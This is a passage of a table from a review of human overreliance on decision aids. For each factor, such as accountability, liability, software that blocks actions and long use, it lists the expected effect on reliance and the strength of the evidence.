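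| Targets are rare | More misses, fewer false alarms | Tested | Good for misses in general, but Evans and colleagues changed the setting as well and did not vary the aid |
| The work is real | Unclear | Tested | Gur and colleagues found better reading in the clinic, but did not measure reliance |
| Accountability for accuracy | Less overreliance | Tested | Mixed, with effects in students but not in pilots |
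| Accountability for speed or compliance | More overreliance | Plausible | Weak |
| Liability | More following where people fear blame for a miss, less where they fear blame for acting on the advice | Tested on mock jurors, plausible for professionals | Moderate for jurors, weak for professionals' behaviour |
| The software blocks the action | More following of right and wrong advice | Tested | Strong, from a randomized trial at work, though the effect faded |
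| Defaults and supervisors' approval | More following of right and wrong advice | Plausible | Weak, because the tools differ in other ways |
| Months of use | Worse performance without the aid | Tested | Conflicting, with a fall in Poland but none in Norway or in Okumura's study |
| The user knows things the aid doesn't | More overrides, some of them correct | Partly tested | Moderate, from experiments in retail |
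| Users choose when to use the aid | Reliance looks higher or lower than it is | Plausible | Clear as a source of bias, but of unknown size |
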